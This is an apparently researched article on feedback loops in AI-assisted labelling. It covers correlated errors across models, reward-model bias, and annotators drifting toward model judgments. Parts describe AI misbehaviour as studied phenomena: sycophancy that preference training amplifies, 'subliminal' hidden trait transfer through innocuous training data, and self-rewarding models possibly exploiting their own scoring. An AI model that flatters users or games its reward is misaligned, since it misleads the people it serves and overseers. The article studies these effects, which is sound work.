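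| | Assistant that repeats 10 errors | Assistant that repeats 60 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 60 |
| Both models right | 820 | 880 |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 94% |
| κp | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The raw figures look fairly similar, but the second assistant confirms six times as many errors.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging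 Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. There, two models from one company matched about 2 percentage points more often than others, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same difference in accuracy about 5. Models from different companies can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

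Goel and colleagues also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity (κp) to others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

These models are now old, but the pattern holds among newer ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies in 400 pairs with reference answers. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At that correlation and accuracy, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60%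 of the time, and with only two replies, it makes the same wrong choice. The case of 60 repeated errors in 100 is therefore realistic for these models.

A weaker assistant from outside this group, such as a small model that anyone can download, would repeat about 43% of a leading commercial model's errors, the reported averages imply. A leading model from another company would repeat about 48%. The small models' overlap is this high, even though their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, because they were right on only 66% of pairs. They would also make about three times as many wrong suggestions overall as a leading model. Annotators might catch more of those if a weak model's errors are easier to see, but Hossain and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

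Models with different designs may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with three language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

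The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on its 84 most confident errors on graded scales. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the rate would have been 50.3%. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

This is a problem for a team that accepts confident labels without human review and hopes a second model will catch the mistakes. One of these language models would have disagreed with only about 4% of Jev's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated sending only the uncertain items to a language model. This saved money, but with the cheaper judges it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test data.

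Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### What a model gains from another model's labels

Similarity between the two models also affects how much one can learn from the other's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks, with no human review. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models that labelled for them. The larger models gained less on tasks where the two models were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Part of this reflected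 the difference in accuracy between the models, and adjusting for that weakened the correlation to −0.35.

The larger models did not copy every error. Some test items were ones that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could get right after training on correct labels. The larger model still got 71.9% of these right after training on the smaller model's labels. A model can therefore resist some wrong labels when its earlier training points to the right answer, but it has no such protection against errors it already makes. The assumption that a new model repeats every error in its labels is thus too pessimistic for errors the two models don't share, and more reasonable for those they do.

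Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84, and was 0.35–0.65 after adjusting for the answering model's accuracy. If such marks served as suggestions, annotators would see errors by models similar to the judge already marked as correct. The researchers note that proving similarity causes the higher marks would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

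### Why models make the same errors

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so an error that is common on the web can end up in all of them. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6-sol, a close relative of one of the judges in the comparison, to label artificial examples. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell how many of Decider's 626,033 training examples came from this source, and Jev's training data are secret.

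Training on preferences is a less likely explanation for correlated errors. When Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models as preference judges, the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The experiment was small compared with the training of commercial models, so it doesn't rule out an effect at that scale.

Models may also share mistakes that people commonly make. If annotators hold the same misconception, they would give the wrong label even without a suggestion, so these errors don't count toward p or q. Changing the assistant or hiding its suggestions wouldn't remove them. If only some annotators hold the misconception, a suggestion that repeats it may persuade the others. Shared errors could then have a higher carry-through rate than other errors. If their q were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the 60 shared errors in the example would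 produce 54 confirming labels, up from 42.

A team can learn little about shared blind spots from which companies made the models, but it can compare the models' outputs directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much each pair's texts had in common by compressing them together with a file-compression program. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers in ten separate tests as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). The relationship was modest, and a team that has independently labelled items would learn more by counting the errors the models share on them.

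### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An assisting model may also influence a trained model through labels that contain no errors. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list, then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, in which a human reviewer would find nothing to correct. The student then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

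In the original experiments, the effect largely depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model, the general-purpose model that exists before final training. Later work found exceptions, but the effect was much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under the cat instruction. A student from the same Qwen model then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to internal patterns specific to each model. These patterns leave traces in the number lists, and the traces have less effect on a model with different internals.

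Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, and not when they updated the whole model. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One student model named wolves in 97.9% of answers when these instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

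Preference labels can carry a trait too, although each contains only one bit of information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote lists of numbers. A judge from the same base model, instructed to love a certain animal, then picked the best and worst lists. The researchers trained one student to favour the judge's picks and another to favour the opposite. The first gave the target animal a higher probability on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is roughly chance.

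A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect when the students learned only from the preferred lists, but weakened it when they learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected lists. The judge's picks came from its internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge to choose between two lists in the ordinary way, the same test gave 0% for cats and 12% for lions, so the trait did not transfer in the intended direction.

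Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied student models that learned only from a judge's scores of their own output. They found reliable transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of text, but the shifts were small and rarely changed the answer a student gave. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. In further tests, judges instructed to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers shifted some students toward those traits and a few away from them.

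When a model helps label training data for its own next version, the two share a base model, which is the condition for this effect. The loop is therefore more exposed to it than one with an unrelated assistant. However, none of these experiments included people who edited or rejected the model's output, and the clearest results came from large amounts of unedited model text or from scores based on internal probabilities. A one-word label that an annotator has approved may have a much weaker effect.

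### Faulty answer keys and near-miss options

Some of the measured overlap may come from wrong answer keys rather than shared errors. If a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), a paper on physics-style multiple-choice analysis, warns that wrong answers concentrated on one option can come from a shared misconception, a wrong key or a second defensible option.

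When most or all models miss a question, the answer key or the grading is sometimes at fault. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) re-examined exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in a different format. On another problem, all four models gave an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram.

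Wrong reference labels inflate the correlation between models' errors most when the models are accurate. Suppose two models make real errors on 5% of yes-or-no items, independently of each other, and a random 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Each model would appear to err on about 9% of items, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. A weaker model with real errors on a third of items would show a correlation of only 0.09 with either of them. Hossain and colleagues measured similar correlations of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between leading and small models. They found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed their result, but they tested this on small models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter little.

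Human ratings raise the same doubt. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The models may have been confidently wrong together or agreed with a reasonable minority of raters.

*FinExam-10K* (2026) found that a median of 92.3% of the models' wrong answers to a hard finance question fell on one option, compared with 60.5% expected by chance. Exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, which explains why the models agree, but the answer they agree on is still wrong. Exams may nonetheless exaggerate how often models agree on a wrong answer in ordinary labelling, where nobody has designed the alternatives to mislead.

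Questions without listed options avoid this problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure is harder to interpret, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

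## The loop in preference training

In many of the cases so far, an expert or an answer key could in principle show whether a label was right. A preference label records only which of two outputs a person liked better, so it is harder to show afterwards that a suggestion misled the person. Developers train a reward model on these labels, then use its scores to train a chatbot.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small town's bridge opened. Answer A gives an exact year, with no source and no sign of doubt. Answer B gives only the decade, with a note that records differ. The chatbot has no good evidence for the exact year, but the assisting model rates A higher, and some raters who would have chosen B without help agree with it. From many such pairs, the reward model learns to score precise, unqualified answers highly, and training then makes the chatbot produce more of them. If the next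 assisting model starts from that chatbot, it is likely to rate such answers highly too.

Reward models can favor answers for their style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the phrase. When the phrase came before the correct answer, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing a single direction from each model's internal activations reduced this bias, which suggests that the pattern is simple. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and judge models also preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and looks for the cause in the preference data. Neither paper attributes these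 biases to model suggestions, and human taste alone could have produced them.

### What a suggestion does to the reward

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one output to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r is the score of each answer. If a share s of raters prefer A, the gap that fits their labels is the logarithm of the odds:

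$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose 40% of independent raters prefer the confident answer A. The gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the reward model scores B higher. Now suppose every rater sees a suggestion of A, with a pull of 0.5. The share moves half of the way from 40% to 100%:

$$0.4 + 0.5\,(1-0.4) = 0.7$$

Half of the raters who would have chosen B switch, so the wrong-approval rate is also 0.5. The gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85, and the reward model now gives the higher score to the answer that most raters would have rejected.

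A much weaker pull would also have reversed the sign. The reversal happens once the pull, α, exceeds (0.5 − s)/(1 − s), which is 0.17 in this example. If independent raters split 45 to 55, a pull of just over 0.09 is enough, whereas a split of 10 to 90 requires about 0.44. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to reverse. Mixing in independent labels weakens the effect, so with a pull of 0.5 and a 40–60 split, the sign changes only if more than a third of the labels are assisted.

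As with the raven labels, the reversal lasts if the new assisting model always suggests the higher-scoring answer, because 70% of the labels then favour A again. If the model suggests A only as often as the previous labels favoured it, the share of labels favouring A falls from 70% to 55%, then to 47.5%, and approaches the 40% from independent judgments.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

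Many preference labels may come from people with no settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated very similar material twice. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot reply ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs, or about 20%. The median annotator's rate was 56.4%. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help.

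Some of these inconsistencies were systematic. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, 70.8% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings agreed to within 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

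In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters remember and defend their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their decisions. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. The explanation page did not show the two replies side by side, so poor memory may explain part of the result. Some participants also seem to have noticed a swap without objecting.

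Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could also destabilize preference labels by shifting many raters' preferences in the same direction. They present no new data, but their arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preferences have shifted by δ, the overall share shifts by fδ, however many raters there are. Correlation between raters also reduces the effective panel size. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

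A model's recommendation that every rater sees can also sway them all in the same direction, and raters with weak preferences have less reason to reject it. This is an inference, because none of these three papers tested how raters respond to a model's recommendation. Raters whose scores vary at random might ignore it.

### From a small bias to a common behaviour

Developers usually train the chatbot to earn a high average score while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, often its own starting version. Let β be the strength of this penalty and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability of giving answer y. The ideal result of training is

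$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the chatbot initially gives the two answers equally often, the outcomes are as follows.

| Penalty (β) | Share of A after training on independent labels (40% for A) | Share of A after training on assisted labels (70% for A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% |
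| 0.2 | 12% | 99% |

At a penalty of 1, the chatbot reproduces the split in the labels. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's share. This is useful when the majority is right, since training can turn a moderate preference for honest answers into a dependable one. But it also enlarges small mistakes. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the share of labels that prefer answer A moves from 50% to 53%, which changes the reward gap by only 0.12. At a penalty of 0.1, that change would raise A's share of the chatbot's answers from 50% to 77%.

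Real answers vary in many ways at once, so a single pair can't show whether a behaviour will spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^{r/β} for answers with and without it. After ideal training, the share changes by

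$$p'-p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The behaviour spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. This training can't spread a behaviour the starting model never shows, because p(1 − p) is then zero. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate m₁, so a behaviour can spread even if it lowers the average score.

Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers, which optimises more strongly for the reward, made the selected answer more likely to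 be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less likely on the others.

Developers may not notice that a reward model is damaged if they look only at its accuracy. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive. It halved with about 16% of labels wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. Close comparisons are also the ones where a weak suggestion can change the majority.

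Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers no higher than randomly chosen ones, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of options grew. These reversals were random or targeted at particular pairs. A model's suggestions could instead push many labels toward the same feature, which would give the reward model a false pattern to learn.

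### Critiques shown to human reviewers

In the mildest form of model involvement, the model supplies only a critique and a person gives the rating. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors reviewing the code started from a form that CriticGPT had already filled in with its comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

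When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results covered serious problems more fully than critiques contractors wrote alone. The edited critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's unedited output. The contractors therefore removed some of the model's false claims and left others in. If developers trained the next critic on these edited critiques, it would learn the remaining invented bugs as examples of good reviewing.

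In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of these cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that CriticGPT found real errors people had missed, but it can't show how many. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so they may have been worse to begin with, and the contractors had seen its critiques when they rated them.

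McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings, because the comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but warned that critics could introduce "new consistent biases" into the labels. The evidence that critics help reviewers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve a model trained on the reviewers' ratings.

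### Preferences given by a model

Developers can also use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model, rather than a human rater, chooses the better answer and so supplies the preference labels for the reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI labels with human labels, using a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label answers and a much smaller version as the chatbot.

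For summaries, people preferred the chatbot trained with AI labels to a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the chatbot trained with human labels. In a direct comparison, people liked the two chatbots equally. Longer answers accounted for part of the gain over the baseline, and the figures fell to 59% and 61% after the researchers adjusted for length. In a test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of answers from the chatbot trained with AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained with human labels.

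A labeller the same size as the chatbot was enough to improve it. People preferred the trained chatbot's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, or 59% after the length adjustment. This labeller agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large labeller. It was also strongly biased by the order of the answers. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose the same position 56% of the time, nearly always the second.

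Lee and colleagues largely cancelled the labelling model's position bias by showing it every pair in both orders and averaging the results. This can't remove a preference for confident answers, because the model favours the confident answer in either order. A labeller can therefore be useful despite many errors if they cancel, but even a few errors can do harm if they all favour one kind of answer.

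In another experiment, the labeller was the same model that training started from. It scored helpfulness directly, without a separate reward model, and people preferred the trained chatbot to the starting one 66% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's own judgments can improve its answers, since people made the final comparison. But the experiment covered only one round, and the paper warns that training may amplify biases in the labeller's preferences.

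A model's preferences are not necessarily steadier than a person's. Wu asked 15 models to compare answers and then told them, wrongly, that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when the prompt correctly stated their choice and pressed them to change it, 13 models switched in a median of 91.4% of responses. Removing DeepSeek-R1's earlier reasoning from the conversation raised its acceptance of the false claim from 1.5% to 51.7%.

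### A model that rates its own answers over rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had each version of a model judge the answers that would train its successor. They first used a small set of human-written and human-ranked examples to train Llama 2 70B to answer prompts and judge answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and the next model was trained on thousands of these pairs. The researchers then repeated the procedure once with the new model.

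| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers it scored 5 out of 5 that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Score on ARC-Challenge, a science test | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Answer length relative to Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

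The improvement in human agreement is the most important result because it means the second and third models had become better at judging other people's answers, not just more likely to favour their own. The researchers also compared 50 answers from each model with a baseline in a blind test, and later models won by wider margins. But some measures of judging had stopped improving by the third model, science scores fell, and answers more than doubled in length. People and models often favour longer answers, so length may account for some of the higher win rate. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off and did not establish whether the model had begun to exploit its own scoring.

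The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers suggested that the method mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the method to mathematics by having the model judge one reasoning step at a time, which gives it a smaller claim to check.

Convergence alone does not show that a model has learned to give answers people would agree with. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. They proved that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. But success in their proof means that the model puts more than half of its probability on its top-ranked answer, whether or not people would agree with it. As with the majority-vote rewards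 described earlier, training strengthens that answer even if it is wrong. In an ideal update with a penalty of 1, each round squares the answer's odds against a single rival.

Whether a bias grows from round to round also depends on which model each training run starts from. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.12 with a penalty of 0.1 raised the share of A from 50% to 77%. If developers continue from the trained chatbot and the new labels contain the same bias, the share rises to 92% in the second round and 97% in the third. If they restart from the original model each time, the share stays at 77%.

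In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much the same difference in practice. They gave small language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer the latest version's answers to the original model's. This imitates raters who always like the newest model best. When each round continued from the last, the trait reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. In the one exception, it grew but stopped growing after the second round.

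In one set of experiments, training models to imitate earlier outputs, without preference pairs, strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. When it did, the text usually deteriorated, and one model ended up replying almost entirely in emojis. A developer would quickly notice such deterioration. The effects of preference training were harder to notice, because most of the models that became more superstitious still wrote coherently.

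Restarting is a useful precaution, but it resets only the model being trained. If the assisting model still suggests the confident answer, the new labels will favour that answer again. Yuan and colleagues continued from the previous model in each round, the same setup in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

### When judging is easier than answering

These loops can improve a model because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A person who can't write a program may still see that it crashes, and a chatbot that sometimes gives a harmful reply may recognise the harm when asked to look for it. Training on such judgments makes good answers more frequent. This can work even if the labeller knows no more than the chatbot, provided it picks the better of the chatbot's attempts more often than not and doesn't favour a particular kind of mistake.

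Written criteria can bring a model's judgments closer to people's. Before self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues' baseline model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when its instructions awarded points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, but on only 26.6% with a different five-point scale. More detail does not always help. Lee and colleagues found that fuller instructions raised the labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, but left it almost unchanged on helpfulness (67.8% to 67.6%).

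Labels are more reliable when raters can check them against a known answer. To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted bugs into working answers and described each one, so raters could see whether a critique had found a known bug. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which concentrated the training data on the critic's failures. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attributed to lower agreement among raters who had no known bug to refer to.

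The advantage disappears when checking an answer requires the same information the model lacked when answering. McAleese and colleagues noted that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique or to notice an important problem it omits. The limited gains in mathematics fit this pattern, although Yuan and colleagues also attributed them to the small number of reasoning tasks in their starting data. For a question about the bridge, a judge that lacks the date can compare only the tone and detail of the two answers, and the invented year may look better on those grounds.

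A rule against unsupported confidence doesn't solve this by itself. Shapira and colleagues showed how to stop sycophancy from spreading by subtracting just enough reward, with the smallest possible change to the rest of the model's behaviour. Their method needs a reliable detector of agreement with a false belief. For the bridge, a similar detector would have to tell a supported date from an invented one, which is the judgment the assisting model got wrong. It would need the town's records or another source outside the loop.

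## When annotators' own standards move toward the model

An annotator who has read thousands of a model's suggestions may begin to judge as the model does even when no suggestion is shown. The calculations so far excluded this effect by holding the independent judgment h fixed. If h moves, independent labels shift along with assisted ones, and the loop can settle between the annotators' initial judgments and the first model's.

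Suppose that in each round people move a fraction γ of the way from their own view h to the model's view m. Call this fraction the drift (it has nothing to do with the correlation and the trust level that used the same letter earlier). The next model learns the assisted labels perfectly, so

$$m' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha m, \qquad h' = (1-\gamma)h + \gamma m$$

The model travels 1 − α of the gap toward the people, and the people travel γ of it toward the model. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap by α − γ, so it shrinks to nothing. The two equations also imply that γm + (1 − α)h has the same value after a round as before it. When m and h finally meet at a common value x, this sum equals (1 − α + γ)x, which gives

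$$x = \frac{\gamma\, m_0 + (1-\alpha)\,h_0}{1-\alpha+\gamma}$$

where m₀ and h₀ are the starting views. The weight on the model's starting view is γ/(1 − α + γ). Suppose annotators would at first score a kind of reply at 60 and the model scores it at 90.

| Pull (α) | Drift (γ) | Weight on the model's starting view | Final score | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 9.8 |
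| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 70 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 23.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 80 | 13.3 |

Agreement between the annotators and the model becomes perfect in all four cases, so it can't show which of them moved. For a given pull, agreement improves faster when annotators drift, because they and the model are moving toward each other. To find out which moved, a team needs judgments made before the loop began or by people who have never worked with the model.

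Drift does more damage if training adds a fresh error each round. With a pull of 0.8, a fresh error of 1 point and fixed standards, the model ended up 5 points off. With a drift of 0.1, the gap between model and annotators settles at 3.3 points, but both then move another third of a point away from the original standard every round. After 30 rounds the model is about 12 points from that standard, but new independent labels from the same annotators would still show an error of 3.3 points.

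Annotators may also return to their original standards, so how long a shift in judgment lasts matters as much as how large it is. If they move a tenth of the way back each round, the model's error stops growing at 10 points, twice its level with fixed standards.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model social learning in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. With a single person, their model reduces to the same two equations. The full version has many people, who also learn from one another. Its AI takes its first answer from a weighted average of their beliefs, so it has no mistake of its own to pass on, but it can give some people's views too much weight. They proved that if the AI updates too quickly, no choice of weights (beyond isolated exceptions) improves what the group learns across a range of plausible social networks. Slow updating makes such improvement possible. In the annotation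 loop, however, slow updating also gives people longer to drift toward whatever the first model got wrong, a drawback their model leaves out.

### Evidence that people's own judgments move

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) directly measured this drift in people's standards. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" for 53.1%. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers labeled 65.3% of new sets "more sad".

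A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, in each of 300 trials, they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the trials where it disagreed with them. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted. Across the 300 trials, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", a large effect (a standardised difference of 0.84). The rate rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50, about three-quarters of the way from the group's own baseline to the classifier's rate.

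When the answers came from other people, participants' first answers hardly changed (51.5%, against a baseline of 50.6%). The classifier was more biased than those people, but participants' beliefs about the source of the answers also mattered. Those who believed that the classifier's answers came from a person drifted less, reaching 55.3% in the last block.

The drift was much smaller in a task with a numerical answer, in which 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots heading right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials, or 8% of the algorithm's overestimate. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so drift toward a good model can improve independent judgment. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equal measured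 influence.

Glickman and Sharot demonstrated each half of the loop but not repeated rounds, because they did not train another classifier on the shifted answers. They also did not test whether the shift lasts. Their participants came from Prolific, where many researchers find annotators, but these participants had no written guidelines and saw each item only briefly. Trained annotators can look again and consult a rule, which should make them harder to shift, but they may also see a model's suggestions for months.

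Other experiments show that the effect outlasts the suggestions, at least briefly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task repeated its errors after it was gone. They were following a simple rule, such as counting a tissue sample as positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. People could apply the rule well without help, so ambiguity can't explain the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), the same researchers had people classify 60 samples with the AI and then 25 alone. A general warning that AI can be wrong reduced the inherited bias, but warned people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had worked unassisted throughout.

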